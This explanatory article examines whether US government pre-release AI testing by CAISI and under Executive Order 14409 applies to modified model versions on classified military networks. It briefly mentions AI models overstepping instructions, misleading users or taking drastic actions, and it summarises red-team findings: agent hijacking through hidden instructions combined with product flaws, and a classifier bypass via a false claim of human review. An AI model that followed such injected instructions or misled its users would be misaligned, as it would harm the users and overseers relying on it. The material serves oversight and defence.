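# Does a government's pre-release security review of an AI model cover the altered version used on classified military networks?

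## The model that is reviewed and the system that is deployed

Pre-deployment review is government testing of an AI model before its public release. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, does this testing under voluntary agreements with the companies that build the models. The Department of Defense, which the current administration calls the Department of War, installs models from some of the same companies on its classified networks. On 1 May 2026, the department announced agreements with eight companies, including Google and Microsoft, to deploy their AI on those networks. Four days later, CAISI's parent institute, NIST, announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI would test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

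Suppose that CAISI tests a model in spring. The developer releases it to the public in summer, with filters that block dangerous requests. In autumn a contractor installs it on a classified network. This version refuses fewer requests and has new tools for searching an intelligence database and running code. An officer who has to decide how far to rely on it has the findings from spring and needs to know which of them still apply.

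The answer depends on what changed between spring and autumn, what the testers were trying to find out, and whether the officer wants evidence or permission.

### The layers of a deployed model

The system a user sees on the screen is made of parts that different people control. The exact combination of those parts is the model's configuration.

The bottom layer of a deployed AI system is the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. They hold its abilities and its trained habit of declining certain requests. The most detailed public account of how weights reach a military network is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in a lawsuit that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, brought after the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk. Neither side disputed that a deployed Claude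 model does not change with use and that Anthropic cannot alter it after installation. Updating it means training a new model and replacing the old one. Someone with the weights file can confirm that the weights are the same by checking the file against a recorded digital fingerprint, but someone who can only send prompts has to guess from the answers.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples. It changes the weights, which may change what the model knows and what it refuses to do. A developer can fine-tune a model before delivery, and a customer can do so afterwards if it holds the weights and has the equipment, as is normal with open-weight models that anyone may download. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said that the May agreements included open-source suppliers as well as proprietary ones, according to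 Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). A fine-tuned model may keep the original's product name, so the name doesn't show whether anyone has retrained it.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before anything the user types. Whoever builds the application writes it and can change it in minutes without retraining the model. Military staff now build some of these applications themselves. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes a Pentagon task force at Fort Campbell that built an agent (a model set up to carry out a task in several steps) and cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. The War Department counts hundreds of thousands of agents in the first five months of GenAI.mil, its unclassified AI platform. People outside the platform can't see an agent's instructions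 unless someone shares them.

Classifiers are separate models that screen inputs or outputs and can block them. The party that runs them can loosen them or switch them off without changing the main model's weights, and the contract determines which party may do so on a military network. The commercial Claude service has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. A block by a classifier and a refusal by the model can look much alike to a user. "Fewer refusals" in the autumn version could therefore come from fine-tuning, a new system prompt or a missing classifier, and a user could not easily tell which.

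Monitoring means keeping a record of how the model is used and having someone read it. Claude Gov, the line of Claude models for national security customers, has a monitor that gives prompts a risk score. The monitor cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot read the scores, so the customer decides how to respond. The Government Accountability Office, the watchdog of Congress, surveyed ten officials in charge of ten Pentagon AI projects, and three did not know whether continuous monitoring would follow deployment, as KJZZ reported in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The ten projects, which included target recognition and surveillance systems, are a small sample of more than 300, and some were at an early stage.

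Tools let a model run code, search, send messages and operate other software, as well as answer questions. The customer or its contractor attaches these tools, and a person outside the network would learn of a new one only from its effects, if at all. A language model can depart from its trainers' aims, and the District Court recorded as undisputed that this risk grows when the model acts with little or no human supervision.

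Data connections determine what the model can read. The owners of the data control these connections, which change constantly because the documents behind them change. Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom described a hypothetical case in MeriTalk. An organisation connects a model to maintenance schedules, supply records, equipment readiness data and deployment information, each properly protected. Someone asks which units will have readiness problems in the next 60 days, and the answer is an assessment of military weakness that no single source contained. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief adds two hazards that require no change to the model. A summary may reveal material that the user has no clearance to see, and a stale or poisoned document may produce a confident wrong answer.

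Finally, the deployed system includes its users and the rules on who may log in and what they may ask. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into refusals because it was using the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission. The usage policy for Pentagon platforms had fewer restrictions than the commercial one and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. That policy is purely contractual. Anthropic cannot enforce it technically and does not directly see how the Pentagon uses the model.

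### Classified networks and Impact Levels

The Pentagon's Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) sorts cloud services by the sensitivity of the data they may hold. The scale in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) starts at Impact Level 2, which covers data such as material cleared for public release. Levels 4 and 5 cover more sensitive unclassified information, and Level 6 covers information classified up to SECRET. A Level 6 service must run on infrastructure separate from the provider's other clouds, and users reach it through SIPRNet, the Pentagon's secret-level network, or other approved circuits. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* calls this a closed, self-contained environment. DISA expects the infrastructure to be an exact or close copy of the provider's commercial offering. That expectation applies to the cloud,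 and a model running on it may still have quite different safeguards from its commercial counterpart.

DISA's guide does not define a Level 7 because it excludes missions above SECRET. Breaking Defense calls Level 7 "a semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems. DISA removed a section on cloud services above SECRET to avoid confusion, according to the *CC SRG v1r2 Revision History*. Oracle, one of the eight companies, lists its government clouds under Levels 2, 4, 5 and 6 and then names Top Secret and Special Access environments separately, as Edwards noted in *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (2026). "Level 7" thus indicates that a network handles material above SECRET, but unlike "Level 6", it does not refer to a published set of requirements.

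The separation protects secrets, but it also cuts the developer off from the model. On an ordinary commercial service, prompts go to servers run by the developer or a cloud partner, so the developer can look for patterns of misuse, tighten a filter the same day or close an account. It can do none of this on a closed network. Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it had no visibility into its deployed models and no "kill switch" for them, as Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026). The District Court later agreed that the company cannot read prompts, alter the model or shut it down once it hands the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor.

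The Pentagon had at first claimed the opposite. In a March 2026 memorandum, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. By the time of the ruling, the government's lawyers had shifted their main concern from live access to the risk that a future version would be tampered with. The technical account rests largely on a declaration by Anthropic's head of public sector business. The company had an interest in showing that it lacked control, but the government offered no evidence against the account and relied on part of it. The account covers only Anthropic's arrangements, and other developers may have agreed to different ones.

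### Who does what

CAISI tests models for capabilities and risks relevant to national security, before release and sometimes after. According to NIST, it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, often on versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Specialists from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. The office has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though it signed its agreements as CAISI. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that the office has a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and that it has stopped publishing its research. Outsiders therefore have less information than before about exactly which version of a model CAISI tested.

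The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and the security of government systems, has a key role in the government's new voluntary testing programme. Its deputy director wants access to "all" models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). Executive Order 14409, signed the same year, provides for early government access to the most cyber-capable models but does not require them to be formally approved. Breaking Defense cites reports that the NSA also uses Anthropic's Mythos model.

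Developers train the models, choose the safeguards for the commercial version and supply the version the customer has contracted for. The Pentagon buys models, decides where they run and accepts the risk of running them. Before a new Claude model goes into operational use, the Pentagon and the cloud companies that host it each run their own security tests and evaluations, which Anthropic neither performs nor supervises. These tests and evaluations are separate from CAISI's work.

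### Four questions a review may answer

A model described as "tested" may have had its capabilities or its safeguards evaluated. A capability evaluation measures how well the model can do a task, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, when given as much help as possible. Testers often want the safeguards off for this, because a refusal would hide the ability. In a safeguard evaluation, testers act as someone intent on misuse and count how often they get past a particular set of defences.

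Other tests check how the model behaves when nobody asks it to cause harm. Testers give it an ordinary job and watch whether it oversteps its instructions, misleads the user or takes drastic action on its own. A capable model with strong filters can still do badly on these tests, because filters built to catch malicious users may miss the model's own misbehavior when the user is honest.

The remaining question is whether the model is reliable enough for a given task. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons partly on these grounds. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake would be. Much of the Pentagon's own evaluation also seems to address reliability. According to the District Court, evaluators send a model prompts that imitate real uses and compare its responses with model baselines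 and human responses. A good result on one task is weak evidence of reliability on another, so the officer in the autumn scene would need to know which tasks the evaluators chose.

### Evidence and permission

People who say that a review "covers" a later version may mean that its findings are still good evidence about that version, or that an official's decision to allow the system is still in force. Either can be true without the other. Rules may let an authorization stand after a change that nobody has tested. They may also require a new signature even if new tests show that the two versions behave alike.

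DISA's procedure for cloud services separates the assessment of a service from the decision to use it. DISA first grants a provisional authorization to a specific service, not to the company that sells it. A company that builds its software on another firm's authorized cloud can count that cloud's compliance towards its own assessment, but the software still needs its own authorization. The official responsible for a particular mission then decides whether to grant an authorization to operate, a formal acceptance of the risk of running that system with the mission's information.

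CAISI's reviews are voluntary and produce findings rather than licences, so they can carry over only evidence, not permission, to the deployed version. The Pentagon's agreements with the eight companies are separate from these reviews. Breaking Defense reported that the companies' AI was "now approved" for Levels 6 and 7, but the department had announced agreements to deploy it, and its spokesperson said that some companies were still finalising the details. An agreement to supply a model does not by itself authorize anyone to operate it, and neither an agreement nor an authorization is a test result.

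## CAISI: testing models with their safeguards removed

CAISI has tested commercial models since 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI). That August, it signed separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. These gave it access to each company's major new models before and after public release, and provided for joint research on measuring and reducing risks, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The memoranda are not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*), so either company could stop providing models without breaking the law.

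Three months later the institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs. The Pentagon was a founding member through its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the NSA, as were the Department of Energy with ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. More than ten agencies now take part, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Members develop tests and run joint red-teaming exercises, in which they attack a system as an adversary would. The subjects range from nuclear and biological weapons to cybersecurity and conventional military capabilities.

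Pentagon specialists can therefore influence what CAISI tests and learn what it finds. But NIST's description of the taskforce includes no procedure for passing findings to the official who authorizes a particular system on a classified network. Testing and buying are more directly linked on the civilian side, where, according to NIST, CAISI has a memorandum with the General Services Administration to support AI evaluation during procurement.

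The U.S. Department of Commerce turned the institute into CAISI in June 2025 and tasked it with finding vulnerabilities and threats in American and foreign systems. MeriTalk reported that CAISI then renegotiated the 2024 agreements to reflect the new administration's priorities. The partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI continue under updated memoranda, according to a spokesperson in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

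The agreements of 5 May 2026 extended the programme to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST, some of the models CAISI had evaluated by then were still unreleased. A developer can change such a model after the test, or never sell that version. The new agreements also support testing in classified environments. This presumably lets evaluators use secret information in their tests, but it does not mean they test the configuration the Pentagon runs on its own classified networks.

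### What is public about the agreements

The administration did not disclose the details of its agreements with the companies, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's site. The published summaries cover access before and after release, information-sharing, and the use of models with reduced safeguards. They leave out the terms that matter most for a later military version: whether a developer must report changes made after a test, whether a large change leads to a new test, and whether the agreement covers a version built for the Pentagon.

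The Commerce Department later removed the May announcement from its website without explanation, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*, which cites Reuters. The removal does not show that the programme ended. The opening of the announcement is still available in an email bulletin from NIST, and Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported at the time the parts about classified testing and reduced safeguards.

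CAISI's results have also become harder to find. It was still publishing them in May 2026, when NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) put the Chinese model about eight months behind the leading ones. In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented Executive Order 14409, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Budd's office (2026) asked two White House officials to let CAISI publish its research where possible.

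The pause was only partial. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study of another Chinese model, came out in July. In October, CAISI and two other agencies issued voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

CAISI and the developers probably hold the records of which version of an American model CAISI tested. CAISI lost two directors between April and July, which Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained about to the Commerce Secretary. Its staff have since been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). This turnover makes a written record of each tested configuration more important, because the people who remember the details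 may leave.

### What happens in an evaluation

The fullest public accounts of the method are two 2024 reports by US AISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, on models they tested before release. The first, published in November, covers Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), and the second, published in December, covers OpenAI's o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Developers have since replaced both models, and CAISI may have changed its methods, but the reports describe the evidence behind a finding in unusual detail.

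The evaluators began with a practice set of tasks. They checked the results for anything that had limited the model's performance, then adjusted the prompts and the test environment before running the full set.

For many tasks, the evaluators built an agent around the model. Their software sent the model a prompt containing the task, a list of tools and a record of the steps so far. The model proposed an action, such as a command to type. The software carried out the action on an isolated virtual computer and added the output to the next prompt. This repeated until the model finished or ran out of steps. The tools included a command line, a Python interpreter and, for cyber tasks, a program for taking apart compiled software. The evaluation tested the model together with this software and these tools, and another organisation deploying the same model would build a different setup.

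In the American cyber test, o1 attempted 40 challenges from hacking competitions, ten times each, with up to 100 messages per attempt. A challenge counted as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeded. The model solved 18 of the 40 (45%), and the best comparison model solved 14. Specialists from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency then read transcripts and judged how realistic the tasks were.

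UK AISI used its own tasks and found no such lead. At the "technical non-expert" level, o1 solved 79% of tasks and the best comparison model solved 90%. At the next level up, both solved 46%. These results don't contradict the other institute's, because the four-challenge lead it found was small and the two institutes used different tasks. But whether o1 appeared more capable at cyber tasks than its predecessors depended on which institute's test was used.

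Tools could change a result even more. US AISI gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about practical biology. On questions about DNA and protein sequences, the model alone did significantly worse than human experts, but with tools it did better than them.

The version of o1 that the evaluators tested lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public release, and it had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. They worked around the tool and formatting problems, warned that a version with better tool use might score higher, and made no claims about other versions. In both reports, they cautioned that an updated model might yield different findings and that the results did not indicate whether the model was safe or appropriate for release. Those warnings concerned a single commercial product shortly before and after its launch, and a version for a classified network may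 differ much more from the tested model.

### Why developers hand over unguarded models

Because a refusal hides what a model can do, evaluators ask the developer for a version that refuses less.

DualChem, a recent chemistry test that Scale AI developed with CAISI, illustrates the problem. It consists of 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Models generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. They usually answered even when they recognised that a question had dangerous uses. If a developer trained one of these models to refuse such questions, and the graders counted refusals as wrong answers, its score would fall sharply even though its knowledge of chemistry had not changed.

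Unguarded versions also help evaluators test safeguards. A jailbreak gets a guarded model to answer a request that it should refuse. The answer may be vague or wrong, so evaluators need to know what the model would have said without safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that the company gave both institutes versions ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded. The testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against stronger defences. The unprotected versions also let them score harmful answers precisely.

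OpenAI did something similar for the British institute's work on biological misuse. It supplied variants without certain guardrails, switched off selected defences so that testers could probe one part of the system at a time, and disabled the mechanism that bans suspicious accounts, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Real attackers have none of these advantages, so testers can find in weeks some flaws that an outsider might take much longer to find.

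Developers can remove safeguards in two ways, and the choice affects whether test results carry over to another version of the model. A developer can switch off a classifier and leave the model's weights unchanged. It can also supply a "helpful-only" model, trained to comply with requests that the public version would refuse. A helpful-only model's weights usually differ from the public version's, so applying its results to the public version assumes that the difference in training left the relevant abilities intact. This assumption is often reasonable but needs checking.

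### Findings about particular products

In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic described flaws that government testers had found. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirmed the work and referred readers to the companies for details. The details therefore come from the companies, which chose what to disclose and had an interest in showing that the partnerships worked.

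CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer and visits websites for its user. It found two security flaws that could let an attacker take remote control of the systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. At first CAISI thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, an attack in which the agent follows malicious instructions hidden in material it reads. The combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

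These flaws were in one product, with its own software, browser sessions and protections. A different application built on the same model might have neither flaw, but might have others that CAISI never looked for. The repair is also specific to that product and would not reach a closed network automatically.

Anthropic's account concerns its Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block jailbreaks on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Testers found that a false claim that a human had already reviewed the material could bypass an early version entirely. They also built a jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges so well that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of patching that one flaw. The finding therefore applies to the safeguards as they were before the restructuring. Neither the weakness nor the repair affects what a user can obtain on a network that runs the model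 without these classifiers.

The British testers also found faults in how OpenAI had put its product together. These faults let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation, and someone who tested only the model would have missed them.

### Which findings carry over

Suppose that evaluators test a model without safeguards and give it all the help they can. The developer then adds filters and leaves the weights, tools and data alone. A filter can withhold an answer that the model would have given, but it cannot supply one that the model was unable to give. So:

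what the guarded version enables ≤ what the unguarded version can do ≈ what the evaluators measured

The first step is almost a matter of logic, but the second is an empirical claim that holds only if the evaluators elicited nearly everything the model could do. Testing can prove that a model has an ability, but if the model fails a task, the evaluators may simply not have found the right prompt or given it enough attempts.

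Testing a model with its safeguards in place sets no upper limit on how dangerous it could be without them. If the model refuses 98 out of 100 dangerous requests, the test doesn't show what it would have done with those 98 if the safeguards had been removed. The test does set a lower limit, because the model can presumably still do anything harmful that it did despite its safeguards.

The July assessment of Kimi K3 covered both its safeguards and its capability. In a passage that Khanna quoted, it found that the safeguards did not stop the model from attempting offensive cyber operations during the tests. The model achieved no full exploits in 41 tasks, while leading American models achieved them in 20, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. If someone added a good classifier to the model, the safeguard finding would no longer hold. The capability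 finding would, though it might not after further training on examples of successful exploits.

Fine-tuning can add abilities, a new tool can perform a step the model used to get wrong, and a new data connection can give it facts that no evaluator had. Any of these changes can make the deployed system more capable than the model was when tested without safeguards, even if the deployed system has more safeguards.

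| Type of finding | Type of change | Carries over? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit on capability, from a thorough test without safeguards | Safeguards added or partly restored; weights, tools and data unchanged | Yes | Safeguards can withhold abilities but do not add any |
| Upper limit on capability, from a thorough test without safeguards | Fine-tuning, new tools or new data | No | Each can add abilities or information that the test left out |
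| Capability seen in a test with safeguards on | Safeguards removed | Only as a lower limit | Refusals may have hidden further abilities |
| Resistance to misuse, or a flaw in a safeguard | That safeguard removed, replaced or retrained | No | The finding describes a part that has gone or changed |
| Security flaw in a product | Same model in different software | Not without a new check | The flaw may depend on the product's sessions, tools and permissions |
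| Any of the above | Use in a new military task | Not as evidence of reliability | The tests measured misuse or security, not accuracy in that task |

### If the government has already tested the unguarded model

There is a good argument that the Pentagon has little to fear from a version that refuses less, because CAISI has often tested models that refuse even less. The military version then falls somewhere between the public model and the version without safeguards, and the government already knows the worst that the version without safeguards did in testing. A new evaluation would occupy scarce testers to confirm a known limit. This may be enough assurance for an official whose main worry is an insider using the model to plan a cyberattack.

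The argument requires the two versions to have the same weights. An official can check this by comparing digital fingerprints of the weights, if someone recorded one at the time of the test. The fingerprints will not match if the developer fine-tuned the model for government work, or if CAISI tested a helpful-only variant. A mismatch doesn't prove that the two models differ in ability, but someone then has to show that they don't.

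The evaluators must also have elicited nearly everything the model can do, which is the hardest premise to establish. In both 2024 reports, the two institutes expected users to find techniques that would improve on the test results, and they noted that the tests had cost much less than paying a person to do the same tasks. CAISI's first judgement of the ChatGPT Agent flaws was too optimistic, and it revised that judgement after more work. Its resources are also limited, with a budget about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to Independent en Español's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. CAISI can keep testing after release, which should bring its estimate closer to the truth, but a later result helps the military only if it reaches the people running the older installation.

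The deployed model's tools also have to be the same as those in the test, or at least no more powerful. In the autumn scenario of the previous section, the contractor let the model run code and search an intelligence database. The evaluators' agents could already run code in 2024, so adding that ability might change little. But a test without the intelligence database cannot show what the model would piece together from its contents.

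Finally, CAISI must have tested the risks that matter in the new setting. Most of its published work measures how much a model could help someone who means harm, whereas the officer on the classified network is usually an honest user who needs a correct answer. The o1 test counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded once in ten attempts, which makes sense for an attacker who can keep trying until something works. An officer who asks once and acts on the reply needs to know how often the model fails. The TRAINS Taskforce lists conventional military capabilities among its subjects, so unpublished tests may come closer to the officer's needs, but a test of whether a model can do a military task doesn't measure how often it gets that task right.

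Even if all four premises hold, the earlier test gives only an upper limit on how bad an answer can be, and little information about how often users will get a dangerous one. If the public version blocked 99 of every 100 dangerous requests and the military version blocked none, the same requests would produce a hundred times as many dangerous answers on the military network, even though CAISI's upper limit is the same for both.

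## Executive Order 14409: early access without formal approval

CAISI's agreements give the government one way to see a model before the public does. President Trump added another on 2 June 2026 by signing Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. In April, Anthropic had announced that its new model Mythos was exceptionally good at cyber tasks, and the order's review provisions deal only with cyber abilities. The NSA decides which models are skilled enough at cyber tasks to need an early look. The order does not name CAISI and gives CAISI's parent institute, NIST, only an advisory role.

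### The text of section 3

Section 3 gave three officials 60 days to set up the review: the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War (acting through the NSA director) and the Homeland Security Secretary (acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA). They had to consult several others, including the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Secretary.

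Under section 3(a), these officials must develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process, in effect a secret set of tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". They must also determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting CISA, two White House officials and, where appropriate, other people from the Pentagon. "Such a determination" could mean choosing the threshold or judging whether a particular model has reached it. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), takes it to mean both.

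Section 3(b) provides for a voluntary framework in which a developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building meets the definition. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

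News reports often shorten this to 30 days before launch, as Fortune (2026) did. Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to partners, and the public release may come later. The developer can keep training the model or adjusting its safeguards in the meantime. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered a week's access would still comply with the order.

The order does not provide for a verdict when the access ends. It sets no passing standard, lists no possible outcomes, and prescribes no automatic response if officials dislike what they find. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

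Under section 3(c), officials cannot treat section 3 as authority for a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. Agencies keep the powers they hold under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. Ten days after the order was signed, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, against two Anthropic models.

### Weights, a product name or a configuration

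Section 3 applies to "an AI model", a term the order does not define. The order also does not mention weights, versions, safeguards or fine-tuning, so it is unclear what a designation covers.

If the designation applies to the weights, it covers every system that runs them, including one on a classified network with the filters switched off. It would not cover a fine-tuned copy, whose weights differ. If the designation applies to a product name, it covers fine-tuned variants that nobody has tested. If it applies to the configuration that the NSA tested, a military version would need its own designation.

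The threshold most naturally applies to the weights, because it concerns what a model can do, and a filter does not remove that ability. But CAISI's early tests showed that tools can change a model's score greatly, and the order does not specify which tools the NSA's testers should attach or whether they should remove the safeguards first. The classified documents may settle these points.

Section 3 does not address changes to a model after its designation. It does not require developers to report them, and it sets no conditions for retesting and no expiry date for the designation. Officials must "maintain" the benchmarking process, which suggests keeping the tests up to date rather than retesting models they have already tested.

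In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, AI policy consultant De Mooy (2026) argues that any threshold for review needs a way to detect important changes made after a model's main training. She mainly criticizes thresholds based on a fixed amount of computing power, such as the 10²⁶ operations used in earlier federal policy. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning use little computing power, so a developer can make a model more capable without crossing such a threshold. The order's threshold depends on test results, which avoids this problem at the time of the test. But it misses any later changes to the model unless the NSA tests it again.

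Section 3 also does not mention military versions. Section 2 directs the Secretary of War to prioritise the cyber defence of the department's information systems, and gives a similar instruction for national security systems generally. Those provisions concern defending networks and place no conditions on the AI models that run on those networks.

A version built only for the Pentagon also fits the timetable poorly, because the access period ends with a planned release to other trusted partners and such a version might never be released to them. But the order does not exempt it. A developer could submit it voluntarily, and the NSA could run the same tests on it.

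### The unpublished framework

The administration completed the voluntary framework on 1 August, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Fortune, citing Politico, reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had sent edits to a draft in late July. On 4 August, White House staff presented the framework to selected companies. The staff did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so the companies are working largely from memory, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). Outsiders' knowledge of the framework comes from anonymous accounts of those meetings and may be wrong in detail.

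According to those accounts, a covered frontier model is a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". A month later, a source described the definition as the government telling industry "you know what I mean". This vagueness is hard to reconcile with the order, which calls for a threshold based on tests. Either the NSA had not yet set one, or nobody had told the companies what it was.

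According to the accounts, the government will keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it and log who does. Officials from several agencies will take part in the review. Campus Technology reported in *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that in mid-August the White House was still deciding what NIST and CISA would do.

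The access log is meant to protect against theft and leaks. A record of who used a model does not by itself identify which version they used, and none of the reported terms requires a record of the weights, prompts or tools used in a test. The framework may contain such a requirement, since the companies have described only parts of it.

Officials also encouraged the companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This makes sense for reviewing commercial releases, because an early version may differ a lot from the finished one. It helps less with a military version, whose safeguards and tools may differ from those of the commercial product.

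The framework leaves out open models. Its text expressly places no restriction on them after release, according to *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026). Officials told industry they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, according to *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026).

The exemption matters for classified networks because the Pentagon's May 2026 agreements include open-source suppliers. An open model could reach a classified network without review under the order, and the Pentagon or a contractor could then fine-tune it. CAISI can still test open models outside the order's framework.

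### Calls for publication

The White House decided to share the framework's details only with participating companies instead of publishing it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The order does not require publication. Some in industry worry that companies outside the briefings will not submit models under rules they have never read, as Semafor reported in *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

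In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to release the framework. Their letter, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, argued that secrecy favours the largest developers. In October, two Democratic senators asked how far industry had influenced the framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered. There was still no sign of publication by early December.

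On 29 September six companies signed a separate one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls on their models, a team to run the controls, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 3 December the companies agreed with officials to have the team and the auditor in place by the end of the year, as Reuters reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also aim to hold the first board reviews by 31 January 2027.

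The Cato Institute noted in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* that the accord does not specify when or on what grounds the government may intervene. The accord's auditors will examine controls that the developers run, so their audits would give the military little information about a version whose controls the customer runs.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The government influenced a major release before the framework existed. On 26 June OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to "a small group of trusted partners" and said the government had asked it to start this way. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this bad news because the company had planned an open launch that day. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) quotes both statements.

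According to the risk analysis firm RANE (2026), OpenAI said that this kind of government access should not become "the long-term default". OpenAI presented the limited release as the best way to reach wider access. On 8 July, 12 days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had given the green light for a broad launch.

Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the first users. RANE wrote that the federal government had vetted them, and PYMNTS, a business news site, wrote that the administration had approved them. OpenAI said only that it had shared their participation with the government. The difference matters in deciding whether the government acted as a licensing authority, because officials have much less power if they are told who the users are than if they choose them.

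The episode differs from the procedure in section 3. The order provides for government access before a model goes to trusted partners. With GPT-5.6, the partners already had the model, and the government's request delayed the release to everyone else, for which section 3 has no rules. It is also not publicly known whether the NSA had designated GPT-5.6 a covered frontier model. De Mooy pointed out that nobody had defined when the review period began, what could extend it or what would happen when it ran out.

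### Voluntary review or licence in practice

The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, says the order has resulted in the functional equivalent of licensing. It argues that the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the company may release it. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, likewise describes the order as a preapproval regime that is involuntary in practice.

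Both rely on what happened to Anthropic. Two weeks before the GPT-5.6 preview, the export controls had ended public access to Anthropic's newest models. The Center for American Progress infers that OpenAI complied because it feared similar treatment. This is plausible, and a source told Axios that companies take part in the framework to stay in the government's "good graces". But OpenAI has not said it acted out of fear, and a company may also agree to a short delay because it shares the government's concern or wants a good relationship with a large customer.

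The administration says participation is voluntary, and the text of section 3 supports that. Just Security, a law and policy publication, argued that the president could not lawfully have created a permit system without authority from Congress. If officials tried to run one, the courts would quickly stop them. A developer that refused to submit a model would therefore have a strong legal case, at least until the government invoked some other power.

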